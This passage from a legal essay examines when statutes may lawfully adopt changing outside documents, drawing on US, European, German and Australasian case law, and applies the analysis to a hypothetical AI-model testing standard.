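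*Madrid* remains good law. The New Mexico Court of Appeals (2016) declined a worker's request to limit or reconsider it. An Arizona court reached a similar result in *Jesus Gutierrez v. ICA/Masterson* (2011), which concerned a state rule that used the same phrase, "most recent edition". The fifth edition was current when Arizona made the rule, but the sixth was current when a doctor rated Gutierrez's back injury. The court chose the sixth and found no improper delegation.

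In the *Protz* dissent, Baer followed *Madrid* and added that Pennsylvania's legislature had delegated a task to doctors and nothing to the medical association. The doctor who rated a worker had to hold a state licence and a specialist certification and spend at least twenty hours a week in clinical practice. Baer saw the guides as just the method this doctor used. Quoting a judge from the court below, he found it "hard to see what other basic policy choices remain to be made." He also worried about the many other Pennsylvania statutes that rely on current outside standards.

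However, one policy choice remained open. A new edition could change, without a vote, how severe an injury must be to reach the 50% threshold. Baer's argument is stronger for a document that only improves a measurement than for one that also decides how much each injury counts.

### Wages fixed by future union agreements

In 2022 the Washington Supreme Court, which had decided *Dougall*, upheld a law whose content depended on agreements that nobody had yet signed. *Associated General Contractors of Washington v. State of Washington* concerned the minimum wage on public construction projects, which the state sets for each trade and county. A state official, the industrial statistician, used to survey employers and adopt the majority or average wage. A 2018 amendment required the statistician to adopt the highest wage in any collective bargaining agreement for that trade and county, however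 few workers the agreement covers.

Contractors' associations sued, and an intermediate court sided with them because the agreements had not existed when the legislature voted. The supreme court reversed. It held that the legislature had made the policy decision itself by choosing the highest agreed wage, and that the statistician only had to find out what that wage was. It also held that the unions and employers had received no public power, because they negotiate to settle their own employment terms rather than to set wages on public projects. A Michigan court had upheld a similar law on this ground, and the Washington court preferred its reasoning to a 1922 Wisconsin decision that treated a city's adoption of union wages as a surrender of the council's judgment.

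The court found safeguards in the bargaining itself. Employers and unions have opposing interests, so they are unlikely to conspire to inflate the rate, and an employer who agrees to a high wage has to pay it on private projects too. This resembles Burton's point in *Sharpnack* that states pass criminal laws for their own government, because in both cases the people who write the text are bound by it and so have a reason to be careful. State law also let the parties take a dispute about the prevailing wage to the director of the labour department for arbitration.

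The opinion does not mention *Dougall*, but it discusses two other Washington cases. In one, from 1957, the legislature had accepted graduates of foreign medical schools on a list that medical societies had yet to compile. In the other, from 1980, the court refused to let the legal meaning of "osteopathy" depend on what osteopathic colleges chose to teach. The court distinguished both because private bodies would have set the standards in those cases, whereas here the legislature had set one. It set aside the 1957 decision only where that decision conflicts with the state's more lenient 1972 test, which requires general standards and adequate procedural safeguards.

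The court decided *Dougall* in 1977, five years after the state adopted the lenient test, and has neither overruled nor distinguished it here. A person charged in Washington with possessing a drug that became illegal through an automatic federal update could therefore still rely on *Dougall*. The contractors' case is weak authority against such a defendant because it concerned what public projects must pay.

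Sanders (2022), in *No Nondelegation in Washington State*, likewise sees limits to the decision, and suggests the court may not have looked deeper because the law governs public spending and does not regulate private contracts. Sanders directs a centre at the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Sanders also disputes the court's finding that the unions and employers had no delegated power, because the state must adopt whatever wage they agree on. The statistician can check that an agreement is valid and applies to the work, but can't reject its wage as too high. Sanders's argument on this point is stronger than the court's, although the court said the law would stand even if the official had no discretion.

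### California's car standards in Minnesota

In January 2023, Minnesota's Court of Appeals considered a rule that explicitly adopts California's car emission regulations as they change. The federal Clean Air Act lets eligible states choose between federal emission standards for new cars and California's, which are generally stricter. A state that chooses California's must keep its standards identical to them. Chief Judge Segal (2023), in *Minnesota Automobile Dealers Association v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency*, explained that the state agency chose California's standards in 2021. Its rule applies from the 2025 model year and adopts a list of California regulations "as amended". The dealers objected that any future change in California's regulations, however drastic, would automatically become Minnesota law.

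The court upheld the rule, but only after narrowing it. Segal agreed with the dealers that the words "as amended" could be an improper delegation if read too broadly. The agency had explained during its rulemaking that California usually changes existing sections only for "minor housekeeping updates" and puts major changes in new sections, which Minnesota's rule would not adopt. The court adopted this narrower reading and added a limit. Minor changes to existing sections apply in Minnesota automatically, but Minnesota must hold a new rulemaking before adopting a major change, even if California puts it in an existing section.

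For the small changes, the court relied on a 1984 case about state loans to small businesses. The legislature had defined a small business by federal regulations "as amended from time to time". Minnesota's supreme court approved this because a state agency still decided who received a loan and because there were good reasons to coordinate with the federal programme. Segal thought the car rule had an even better reason, since federal law requires identical standards. But the court's solution is in tension with that requirement, because if California makes a major change in an existing section, Minnesota's rule will differ from California's until the agency acts.

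The narrow reading protects the agency's control over the rule, but it also weakens notice. A manufacturer that reads "as amended" would expect every amendment to count. To learn otherwise, it has to read the court's opinion or the agency's explanatory statement, and then judge whether a particular change is major. The court declined to define "major" before a real dispute arose.

### Dorf's account of the costs

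In *Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law* (2008), the constitutional lawyer Michael Dorf defends the practice more candidly than the courts do. He thinks that following another government's law as it changes can save lawmaking effort, produce better rules and help governments coordinate. But he accepts that dynamic incorporation delegates lawmaking power, whereas Burton denied that the Assimilative Crimes Act delegates anything. The question is then whether the benefits are worth the loss of self-government.

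Dorf thinks that democratic loss depends largely on how hard it is to withdraw. Congress could end its reliance on state criminal law with an ordinary statute, but when withdrawal is difficult, in law or in practice, adopting another body's rules comes closer to giving up sovereignty. The problem is most serious when countries agree to follow rules made by an international body, because they get the benefits of cooperation only if leaving is nearly impossible. Seats in that body reduce the loss, but Dorf doesn't think they fully make up for it.

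Practical barriers can also make it hard to drop a technical document. Pennsylvania's legislature could always repeal its reference to the impairment guides, but the rest of the rating procedure depended on them, and after *Protz* the state had no such procedure for more than a year. A state that has built its tests, forms and expert training around one publisher's document may keep accepting revisions it dislikes because it has no replacement ready.

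### How much of this is criminal law

Most of the cases supporting this view concern money or business regulation. New Mexico and Arizona were paying benefits, Washington was setting wages, and Minnesota was lending money and regulating what car makers could sell. None of those courts had to decide whether a person could go to prison under a revision that nobody in the state had approved. *Sharpnack* and the federal drug statutes do involve criminal punishment, but the statute upheld in *Sharpnack* borrows laws that an elected legislature has passed, and the drug statutes have mostly relied on long acceptance.

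Divine (2020), in *Statutory Federalism and Criminal Law*, finds that dynamic incorporation is common in federal civil law but that meaningful uses are rare in the criminal statutes that prosecutors routinely enforce. Divine favors wider use because legislatures find it easier to add crimes than to update old ones. When Divine wrote, for example, 46 states had laws that conflicted with the federal ban on all marijuana use, and Congress had responded only with a temporary budget provision that used state law to limit federal enforcement.

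The version that Divine considers most robust is a federal statute that lets each state create a safe harbour, so that a person who complies with state law faces no federal enforcement. This kind of dynamic reference is easier to defend on notice grounds than the one in *Dougall*, because the borrowed text can excuse conduct but can't create a new crime. The Texas provision on AI has a similar structure, but it refers to a federal agency's document, the NIST profile, instead of state law. Companies still have a reason to follow every revision, since a company that meets only the old version of the profile may lose its protection when a new version appears.

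## The view that changing references are lawful only under conditions

Under the third view, the law may follow a changing document as long as the legislature and the courts keep some control over the result. The statute itself must state the core of the wrong, each change must go through a public procedure, and heavier penalties require stronger safeguards. Courts have developed these conditions mostly in criminal cases about drugs and food, and not all courts require the same ones.

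### An emergency rule in Washington

The Washington court's decision in *Dougall* on 13 October 1977 removed every automatically listed drug from the state's list of controlled substances. On 31 October the pharmacy board restored some of them, including the sleeping pill Dalmane, through an emergency regulation. The Washington Supreme Court's *In Re the Personal Restraint of Powell* (1979) concerns a woman convicted under that regulation.

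The board ordinarily had to give at least twenty days' notice of a proposed rule and let interested people comment. The rule then took effect thirty days after the board filed it. In an emergency, the board could skip the notice and comments. It only had to explain the emergency and file the rule with the Code Reviser, which keeps the state's register of rules, and the rule took effect immediately. Anyone could read the register at the Code Reviser's office in Olympia. The only other notice was a monthly bulletin, which reported that the board had added and rescheduled "certain named substances" but did not name them.

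Jennifer Powell was caught with Dalmane while the emergency rule was in force. She pleaded guilty and received five years, the longest prison term the statute allowed. The state's supreme court later set aside her conviction on both notice and delegation grounds. It did not release her, because she was also serving a five-year forgery sentence.

The court thought the notice was even worse than in *Dougall*. An average person could not be expected to stay in continuous contact with an office in Olympia to find out which drugs were illegal. Justice Stafford added in a concurring opinion that notice only has to be fair or reasonable, and that the state need not show that a defendant actually knew of a rule.

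On delegation, the court applied its lenient 1972 test, which requires adequate safeguards both when an agency makes a rule and when people challenge it. Two earlier delegations had passed this test. One let a state department cap employment agencies' fees, and the other let a department set workers' compensation premiums. But those rules affected only people's finances, whereas the pharmacy board was supplying an element of a felony. Quoting a New York judge's call for "safeguards proportionate to the grant", the court held that a power with such serious consequences needed stronger procedures.

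The emergency procedure offered almost no chance to object. In theory, anyone could petition the board to repeal the rule, but people can't contest a rule they haven't heard of. Someone in Powell's position could object only after the state had charged her with a crime.

The objection in *Powell* is therefore to how the list changed, and it would apply even if a state agency wrote every word of the list. The board adopted the same rule again in November 1977 through its regular procedure, and the court did not criticise that version. But the court declined to decide whether an agency may define the elements of a felony. In another 1979 case, about permits for work that affects rivers and streams, it had let an agency's permit conditions determine what was criminal, but it limited that ruling to offences no more serious than a gross misdemeanour. A delegation that carries a heavier penalty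 might therefore be invalid even if the agency follows better procedures.

### Phentermine in Minnesota

*State v. King* (Supreme Court of Minnesota, 1977) shows what a more careful procedure can achieve. Minnesota and Washington had based their drug laws on the same model act, and Minnesota's had an automatic-update clause like the one in *Dougall*. When the federal government listed phentermine, an appetite suppressant, in July 1973, Minnesota's board held a public hearing, applied the criteria in the statute and filed its own regulation in November 1974 instead of relying on that clause. The state charged Cleora King with possessing the drug in April 1976.

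The trial court dismissed the case because it thought the board could only recommend that the legislature make changes. The supreme court reversed. It found that the legislature had already decided to prohibit drugs that have certain harmful effects and cause dependence, and had told the board what to consider, including a drug's potential for abuse, the scientific evidence about it and the risk to public health. The board only had to determine whether a particular drug fitted that description, and a board made up mainly of pharmacists was well suited to do so.

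This result is consistent with *Powell* on delegation, since one board had held a hearing and the other had not. But the Minnesota and Washington courts disagree on notice. The Minnesota court relied on the old presumption that everyone knows the law, and added that phentermine had been on the federal list for more than two years. It reasoned that anyone who asked whether the drug was legal would have been directed to the Federal Register. Two months later, the Washington court refused in *Dougall* to expect ordinary people to search the Register.

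Justice Otis dissented, and the dissent is more persuasive on notice. The day before the state charged King, the legislature had voted to add phentermine to the statute's own list, effective 1 August 1976. A person who looked up the statute that week would have concluded that possessing the drug was legal until August. To learn otherwise, she would have had to "prowl through" the offices of two state officials. Otis, unlike the majority, tied the quality of the notice to the severity of the penalty, and thought such a search was unreasonable when the maximum was three years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The state's case would have been stronger if it had published the change in newspapers, as Alabama required for its drug regulations.

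### Temporary scheduling in federal law

A fast procedure can satisfy the conditions if it has limits of its own, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Touby v. United States* (1991) illustrates. Under the federal Controlled Substances Act, the Attorney General can add a drug to one of five lists, known as schedules. The normal procedure requires a medical evaluation from the health secretary, who can block the listing. The Attorney General must then weigh eight factors and give the public a chance to comment. This typically took six to twelve months, and drug makers exploited the delay by selling "designer drugs", which were chemically slightly different from banned drugs but had similar effects.

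In 1984 Congress allowed the Attorney General to list a drug temporarily when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". A temporary order requires only thirty days' notice in the Federal Register and consideration of three factors instead of eight. It lasts one year, plus six months if the permanent procedure is under way. The Attorney General delegated this power to the Drug Enforcement Administration, which used it in 1987 to ban a designer drug known as Euphoria. While the order was in force, agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, and a court convicted the couple of manufacturing Euphoria.

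The Toubys accepted that the words "imminent hazard" gave the Attorney General an intelligible principle, the usual federal requirement for a delegation, but argued that Congress must give more specific guidance when regulations can send people to prison. Justice O'Connor, writing for a unanimous court, acknowledged that earlier cases were unclear on this point. She left it unresolved and said the statute would pass even a stricter test because it placed "multiple specific restrictions" on the Attorney General. For example, to put a drug on the most restrictive schedule, even temporarily, the Attorney General had to find a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use and a lack of accepted safety.

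The act also barred courts from reviewing temporary orders, but the government conceded, and the court agreed, that defendants could still challenge an order at their own criminal trials. Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Blackmun, wrote separately that this opportunity was "a constitutional necessity" when criminal law enforces an agency's standards.

The Washington court gave this opportunity less weight in *Powell*, treating a first chance to object after arrest as evidence that the safeguards had failed. *Touby* allows the challenge to come that late because other limits, including advance notice, apply earlier. *Touby* is also weak authority on fair notice, since it decided only whether the delegations were lawful. A federal court could still hold that heavier penalties require stronger safeguards, but *Touby* does not compel that holding.

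### The European Court of Human Rights in 2020

The question reached the European Court of Human Rights through the prosecution of Robert Kocharyan, who was president of Armenia from 1998 to 2008. After a disputed presidential election in February 2008, the police and the army broke up large protests, and ten people died. In 2018, prosecutors charged Kocharyan with overthrowing the constitutional order. The criminal code defined that offence partly by referring to several articles of the constitution, which set out general principles of government. The trial court asked Armenia's constitutional court whether the offence was clear enough, and the constitutional court asked the European Court for advice.

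Aravot's *The Court delivers its advisory opinion* (2020), an Armenian newspaper's reprint of a summary by the European Court of Human Rights, lists four questions. The first two were whether "law" has to meet the same standards of quality in Article 7 of the European Convention, which contains the legality principle, as in the articles on privacy and freedom of expression. The court declined to answer them because it saw no direct link to the charges against Kocharyan. Its guidelines for national courts now cite this opinion to warn that it will not examine questions outside its advisory role. The fourth question concerns changes over time, because it is about comparing an old criminal law with a new one.

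On the third question, the court said that defining a criminal offence by referring to a more abstract text of higher rank, such as a constitution, is not in itself incompatible with Article 7. Because that text becomes part of the offence, the two provisions read together must let people foresee, if necessary with legal advice, what conduct would make them criminally liable. A court applying them must then check whether liability was foreseeable in the particular case.

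The court also advised that the best way to make an offence clear is to refer to the other text explicitly and to set out the elements of the offence in the criminal provision itself. The other text may not extend the offence beyond what the criminal provision covers.

This last condition would matter a great deal for documents that change. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to release a model without testing it for specified dangers, and leaves the testing method to Standard X. A new edition could change the method but not add an unrelated duty, such as reporting energy use. If the statute instead punished any failure to comply with Standard X, the offence would have no core in the statute itself, and a court could not tell whether a new edition had gone beyond that core.

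The opinion draws partly on existing practice. In *The Second Advisory Opinion by the Strasbourg Court under Protocol 16*, Vogiatzis (2021) reports that the court surveyed 41 European states and found that all but two define some offences by referring to provisions outside criminal law. Such wide use makes a general ban unlikely, but the survey doesn't show that every such law is clear. Vogiatzis thinks the court gave useful guidance while leaving national courts to apply it.

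Strasbourg Observers' *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (2020), a post on a blog about the court, is more critical. The court described an explicit reference and a complete statement of the offence as only "the most effective way" of achieving clarity, which implies that other ways are acceptable, but it did not describe them. A national court must therefore decide for itself how far a legislature may depart from the recommended form.

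The opinion also largely leaves out technical documents. It defines legislation by reference as the use of "legal provisions outside criminal law", and a constitution plainly qualifies. An engineering standard written by a private body is not a legal provision in the ordinary sense, and neither is non-binding guidance. A court could still apply the same test to these documents, since the test depends on what a person could foresee from the criminal law and the document it refers to, read together. But it could also require more, because a constitution goes through a public process of adoption and a private standard may not. Advisory opinions are not binding, so national courts could take either approach.

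### Two German blanket offences

German courts have worked out the middle view in more detail, because German criminal law often has to follow European regulations. A European food regulation binds companies directly, but it leaves the penalties to each country. Germany's parliament has often responded with a blanket offence that works in three steps:

1. The European regulation states the duty.
2. A federal ministry issues a regulation that designates which breaches of the duty are crimes.
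3. The statute sets the penalty for those crimes.

Article 103 of the German constitution allows the state to punish an act only if the law defined it as punishable before it was committed. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), this rule is meant to ensure that parliament decides what deserves punishment and that people can foresee what is forbidden. Where a crime carries a prison sentence, parliament's own statute must say clearly enough what is punishable, and the heavier the penalty, the more precise the statute must be.

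In *Verfassungswidrigkeit der Blankettstrafvorschrift des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes* (2016), the BVerfG applied these principles to a statute on beef labels. The defendant ran a company that made meat for döner kebabs. In March 2010 its cold store held 60 kilograms of fresh beef with no labels and another 106 kilograms with incomplete labels. A local court in Berlin fined the defendant €25,000. On appeal, a higher court doubted that the offence was constitutional and referred the question to the BVerfG.

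Under the statute, breaching a European rule on beef labelling was punishable by up to a year in prison, but only if the ministry had designated that breach as a crime. The government argued that the final reference was static because the ministry's regulation cited specific versions of the European rules. It also argued that the ministry had little discretion, because it could act only where necessary to enforce European law, and that people in the meat trade knew which European regulation governed their labels.

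The court rejected these arguments and declared the offence void. Parliament had fixed the penalty but left the ministry completely free to choose which breaches to punish. Readers could not tell from the statute what was criminal and had to wait for the ministry's regulation. The traders' expertise did not change this, because it could only help them understand an offence that parliament had defined, and parliament had not defined one.

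The decision shows that a reference to a fixed edition can still be unlawful if the wrong body chooses the edition. Traders could see from the ministry's citation exactly which version applied, so it gave the notice that a static reference is supposed to give. But German law also requires parliament to make the basic decision about punishment, and here the ministry had made it.

Bülte (2016), in *Weitreichende Sanktionslücken im Wirtschaftsstrafrecht durch die Entscheidung des BVerfG*, warned that the ruling could affect other areas of business crime, although it concerned a beef labelling act that few people had heard of. In October 2018 the government introduced a bill to amend the act and repeal the ministry's penal regulation (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Rindfleischetikettierungsgesetzes und milchrechtlicher Bestimmungen*, 2018).

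The BVerfG upheld a similar offence in *Verfassungsmäßigkeit einer Strafnorm des Lebensmittel-, Bedarfsgegenstände- und Futtermittelgesetzbuchs* (2020). The defendant managed a company that used a high-pressure machine to strip meat from pigs' larynxes. Between December 2008 and February 2010, it supplied another company with this meat, which contained bits of larynx and windpipe cartilage that European law bans from meat products. Germany's food code made breaches of such rules punishable by up to three years in prison, and a ministry again designated the relevant rules.

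The deciding difference was a correspondence clause, under which breaching a European rule could be a crime only if the ministry could have made a matching rule itself under powers listed in the code. The relevant powers here covered measures to protect human health in the making and sale of food, such as banning an ingredient or requiring a particular process. The ministry therefore had to check whether the ban on larynx cartilage was such a measure, and could designate it only because it was.

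In the food code, unlike the beef law, Parliament named the interest it was protecting, human health, and described the kinds of conduct that could endanger it. The ministry and the European lawmakers supplied the technical details. The court upheld the food code even though its maximum penalty was three times that of the beef law, so a heavier penalty does not by itself make a reference unlawful.

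The court only just upheld the food offence, writing that it was "still" ("noch") compatible with the constitution. It acknowledged that readers had to follow a chain of cross-references to understand the offence, but accepted that burden partly because the offence addressed people who run food businesses and can be expected to know their duties or seek advice on them.

One reasonable objection to the court's distinction is that the correspondence clause may exclude little, because much of food law protects health in some way. The regional court that referred the case thought the ministry could still choose freely which rules to designate, and German scholars were divided. The BVerfG replied that the ministry had no such choice, because European law obliged it to designate the rules that fitted the clause once parliament had chosen criminal penalties as the means of enforcement. This reply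 would carry less weight for a private technical standard, because a government usually has no similar duty to enforce one.

The food regulation also shows how criminal law can follow a changing text without adopting every change automatically. An annex to the ministry's regulation stated which version of the European hygiene rules applied. The European Commission amended those rules in October 2008, but the annex, and therefore German criminal law, referred to the older version until 28 February 2009. A company could see from the annex which version applied, and a new version could apply only after a German ministry acted.

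In both decisions, the German court accepted dynamic references within the limits set by democracy, the rule of law and the federal system, but warned that they can shift lawmaking power to others. In 2016 it left open whether offences punished only by administrative fines need less precise authority than crimes. It saw a reason to think so, since such a fine does not express the moral condemnation that a criminal sentence does.

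### Default rules in Australia and New Zealand

A legislature can also set the conditions in general law, so that courts do not have to supply them case by case. Section 14 of Australia's Legislation Act 2003 does this for delegated legislation, the rules that ministers and agencies make under powers from Parliament. Such a rule may adopt an outside document as it exists when the rule takes effect. It may not adopt later changes to the document unless a contrary intention appears, which normally means that the act granting the power allows it. This ban does not apply to references to Australian statutes or to rules that Parliament can disallow.

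The Legislation Design and Advisory Committee's *Does the legislation authorise "incorporation by reference"?*, a guide for people who draft laws, describes a similar default in New Zealand. Amendments to an incorporated document do not become law unless later legislation adopts them or an act expressly lets them apply automatically. Before incorporating a document, an agency must consult on the proposal and be satisfied that the rule clearly identifies the document and that users can obtain a copy with reasonable ease.

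The committee accepts that automatic changes are sometimes justified, for example when an expert body writes the standard and consistency with it is critical to the policy. Drafters may then have to defend the choice before a parliamentary committee. This approach is more flexible than the US federal rule in part 51, and it makes Parliament responsible for each exception.

The committee also warns that documents written for other purposes, such as guidance, are often too uncertain to serve as law, especially when they form the basis for offences. In *Madrid*, New Mexico's supreme court treated a document's separate purpose as an advantage. Both points can be right, because a separate purpose may reduce the delegation problem, but a document meant as advice may use words such as "where appropriate" that give too little notice when a penalty depends on them.

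### A checklist of conditions

The table applies these conditions to a law that makes it an offence to release an AI model without following Standard X. No single authority requires all of the conditions, and the Strasbourg opinion is only advisory.

| Condition | Authority | Application to Standard X |
|---|---|---|
| The statute states the core of the wrong | BVerfG in 2016 and 2020; recommended in the 2020 Strasbourg opinion | The statute names the dangers that developers must test for |
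| The document stays within that core | Strasbourg opinion, as summarised by Aravot; BVerfG in 2020 | A new edition may change the tests but not add unrelated duties |
| The law clearly identifies the document | Legislation Design and Advisory Committee; both German decisions | The law names the standard and shows which edition applies |
| The legislature gives criteria to whoever makes the change | Supreme Court of Minnesota in *King*; U.S. Supreme Court in *Touby* | The statute says what a revision must achieve and what evidence to consider |
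| Each change goes through a public procedure | Washington Supreme Court in *Powell*; Australian and New Zealand defaults, which require a new legal act unless an exception applies | An agency proposes the new edition, takes comments and adopts it |
| People can learn what changed before they face punishment | *Powell*; Otis's dissent in *King* | A public notice identifies the new tests and their starting date |
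| A defendant can challenge the change in court | *Touby*, especially Marshall's concurring opinion | A developer can argue at trial that the agency exceeded its powers |
| Protection increases with the penalty | *Powell* for procedures; both German decisions for precision; left open in *Touby* | A prison sentence requires a clearer statute and a fuller procedure than a small fine |

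## Whether it matters who writes the document

A law may adopt a document written by a government agency, a foreign parliament or an association of companies. US federal courts give agencies wide latitude and have been nearly as tolerant of foreign law, but they apply a separate rule to private bodies. The main test in EU law is whether a choice is important enough to belong to the legislature, but EU law too has restricted delegation to private bodies since the 1950s.

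### The federal rule on private bodies

Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an intelligible principle to guide the agency, and that test is easy to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) gives the example of a delegation the Supreme Court upheld, in which Congress told an official to set "fair and equitable" prices. The Court seems in no hurry to replace the test. According to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*, it declined to hear a refrigerants company's case that gave it the chance to do so. If Congress told an agency to set tests that keep dangerous AI models off the market, and the agency revised those tests every year, courts would very probably uphold the statute.

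Private bodies, by contrast, may help with federal regulation only if they "function subordinately" to an agency that has authority over their work. The rule comes from two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), a statute set miners' minimum wages and maximum hours according to agreements between the largest producers and the mine workers in each district. Smaller producers had to follow terms that their competitors had negotiated. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" and held that it violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

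Congress tried again, and in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld the new scheme. Regional boards of producers now proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission decided whether to approve, reject or change them.

The Court in *Carter Coal* objected to the large producers' interests, not their knowledge of mining. A committee of engineers from the largest AI developers might likewise know more about testing models than any agency does, but still prefer tests that their employers can afford and smaller rivals can't. Their expertise is a good reason for a lawmaker to consult the committee, but it does not remove that conflict of interest.

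Courts decide for themselves whether a body is private. Congress declared that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was not a government agency, yet the Supreme Court has twice treated it as part of the government. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court looked at who created Amtrak, who controls its board and who sets its budget in practice. NIST, whose risk-management profile the Texas safe harbour uses, is a federal agency, so relying on its profile raises no private delegation problem. The American Medical Association, which publishes the guides in *Protz*, is clearly private.

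### Actuarial standards in *Texas v. Rettig*

The federal case closest to a dynamic reference to a technical standard concerns Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. States pay private managed-care companies a fixed amount for each patient, and federal law requires the amount to be "actuarially sound". In 2002 the federal health department issued a rule requiring an actuary to certify each payment rate, following the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, a private body.

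In 2015 the board issued a standard requiring a sound rate to cover the taxes and fees insurers owe. Congress had recently imposed a large new fee on health insurers, so states had to pay their managed-care companies enough to cover it, even though the health department's rule had not changed. Texas and several other states sued.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected their challenge in 2021. It reasoned that the health department kept final authority because it reviewed and approved each state's contracts with managed-care companies. The department could refuse a contract at the end of the process, but by then the board's new standard had changed what every certifying actuary would demand.

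Judge Ho, dissenting when the full court refused to rehear the case, thought the rule was especially hard to defend because it transferred a power to make law and not just to find facts, because an agency rather than Congress had made the transfer, and because the recipient was private. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2022, after Congress had repealed the fee. Law professor Alexander Volokh recounts in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine* that Justice Alito agreed "reluctantly" because of procedural complications and called for the Court to clarify the doctrine in a later case. Alito's main complaint was that a private group had made an essentially legislative decision that cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined his statement, which has no legal force but had the support of three justices, two short of a majority.

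### The private administrator in *Consumers' Research*

The Court considered the private doctrine three years later, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Telephone carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for people who would otherwise lack it. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's expenses and projects the carriers' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to calculate what each carrier owes.

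The Court found the company "broadly subordinate" to the FCC. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget, can revise its projections and sets the final rate. The challengers replied that in practice the FCC approved whatever the company sent it. The Court did not think this mattered, because none of the company's recommendations could take effect until the FCC approved them.

This reasoning gives an agency wide latitude to adopt private standards one edition at a time. If Standard X has a new edition in 2027, the agency can read it quickly, agree with all of it and make it binding. The reasoning supports a statute that adopts Standard X "as revised" much less, because each new edition would then take effect without any agency's approval.

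A defender of such a statute has two replies. The first is that the telephone company was doing the FCC's work, whereas a standards body writes for its own members and Congress uses the result. New Mexico's supreme court accepted this argument in *Madrid*, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not consider it in *Consumers' Research*. The second, which succeeded in *Rettig*, is that an agency keeps control if it decides individual cases. This reply would be stronger if the agency could approve a safe model that failed the latest edition's tests. If the agency had to penalise every developer whose model failed, the standards body would have decided the outcome.

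### Horseracing and the limits of agency review

After *Consumers' Research*, the Court sent several horseracing cases back to the lower courts. In 2020 Congress had given the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit corporation, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to oversee the Authority.

At first the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the act, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement in 2022, and Congress responded by allowing the FTC to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), Judge Duncan held that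 this change cured the defect in rulemaking. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had reached the same conclusion in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025).

The horse owners still objected that a bad rule could bind them until the FTC changed it. Duncan replied that the FTC has sixty days to consider each proposal and can postpone a rule's start date, and that the possibility of such a gap was too speculative to invalidate the whole act. The worry would be more serious for an AI law under which every new edition of Standard X applied immediately and an agency could only cancel it later than it is in the horseracing scheme, where no rule takes effect until the FTC approves it.

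The two courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, search premises, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC. The Fifth Circuit held that this made a private body the real enforcer, and that FTC review of a penalty comes too late. It cited the case of a veterinarian who had forgotten two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer, where the Authority's investigators found them two weeks after the ban began. The Authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and imposed a fourteen-month suspension. An FTC judge upheld the decision, and the FTC declined to review it.

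The Sixth Circuit thought the FTC had enough control because it can reconsider any penalty from scratch and write rules that limit the Authority's investigations. The challengers were also attacking the act as a whole, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) gives a simple example of the act operating lawfully. The Authority watches a video of a race and decides that a jockey used the riding crop too often, then the FTC watches the same video and decides for itself. This example is a fair answer to the attack on the whole act, but FTC review would not help a trainer who had already paid for lawyers or settled for a smaller fine. The department asked the Supreme Court to resolve the split, and the petitions were pending in September 2026.

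A standards body that only publishes documents does not have this enforcement problem, but an AI law could still create it. The 2027 edition of Standard X requires an outside laboratory to run the tests. If a statute let that laboratory forbid a release or impose a penalty, then under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning the statute would also need to give an agency control over the laboratory before it acted, as well as the right to correct it afterwards.

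### Volokh's case against a separate doctrine

Volokh argues that federal law contains no special rule against private delegation. Judges who invoke one are, on this account, mixing up several constitutional rules that ask different things:

- Congress may not give away legislative power. It satisfies this rule by supplying an intelligible principle, whether the recipient is public or private. The Supreme Court has upheld private delegations at least four times and has never used this rule to strike one down.
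- A person who holds significant federal authority on a continuing basis must have a proper appointment. If a private person lacks one, the government can provide it.
- Due process forbids people with a financial stake from using coercive power over others. This explains *Carter Coal*, but it applies equally to a public judge whose pay comes from fines on the people the judge convicts.

Volokh applies the distinction to incorporated documents. If outside rules bind no matter how they change, Congress may have given away legislative power. But the people who wrote the rules don't necessarily hold federal office, especially if they wrote them for their own purposes. Whether there is also a due process problem depends on what the writers stand to gain from one standard rather than another. For Standard X, then, a court would ask whether Congress gave enough guidance and whether the committee's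 members profit from the tests, not whether the committee is private.

The Sixth Circuit gives the best reply. The Constitution assigns legislative, executive and judicial power to three branches and prevents them from trading those powers freely. It would be odd if the branches could still hand their powers, unchecked, to a body that nobody elects and no official can remove. An intelligible principle is enough for delegation to an agency partly because the agency belongs to a branch that answers to voters. In *Consumers' Research*, decided after Volokh's article appeared, the Court also treated private delegation as a separate question with its own test.

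The reply is stronger as an account of current federal law. But the Court found no violation in *Consumers' Research*, and many of the earlier results fit Volokh's explanation just as well. The two positions lead to different results when Congress gives clear instructions to a disinterested private body and no agency reviews its work. Volokh would find no breach of the rule against giving away legislative power, while the Sixth Circuit would object to the lack of review. A statute that adopted each new edition of an independent body's standard would be close to that case.

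Volokh does not defend every private regulator and, in a brief reproduced on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes the horseracing Authority as unaccountable. The Reason Foundation's brief in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* argues that the Authority's members are federal officers whom the President should have nominated, whatever the statute calls them. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because, under Supreme Court precedent, the Authority is not part of the government.

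### Foreign and international authors

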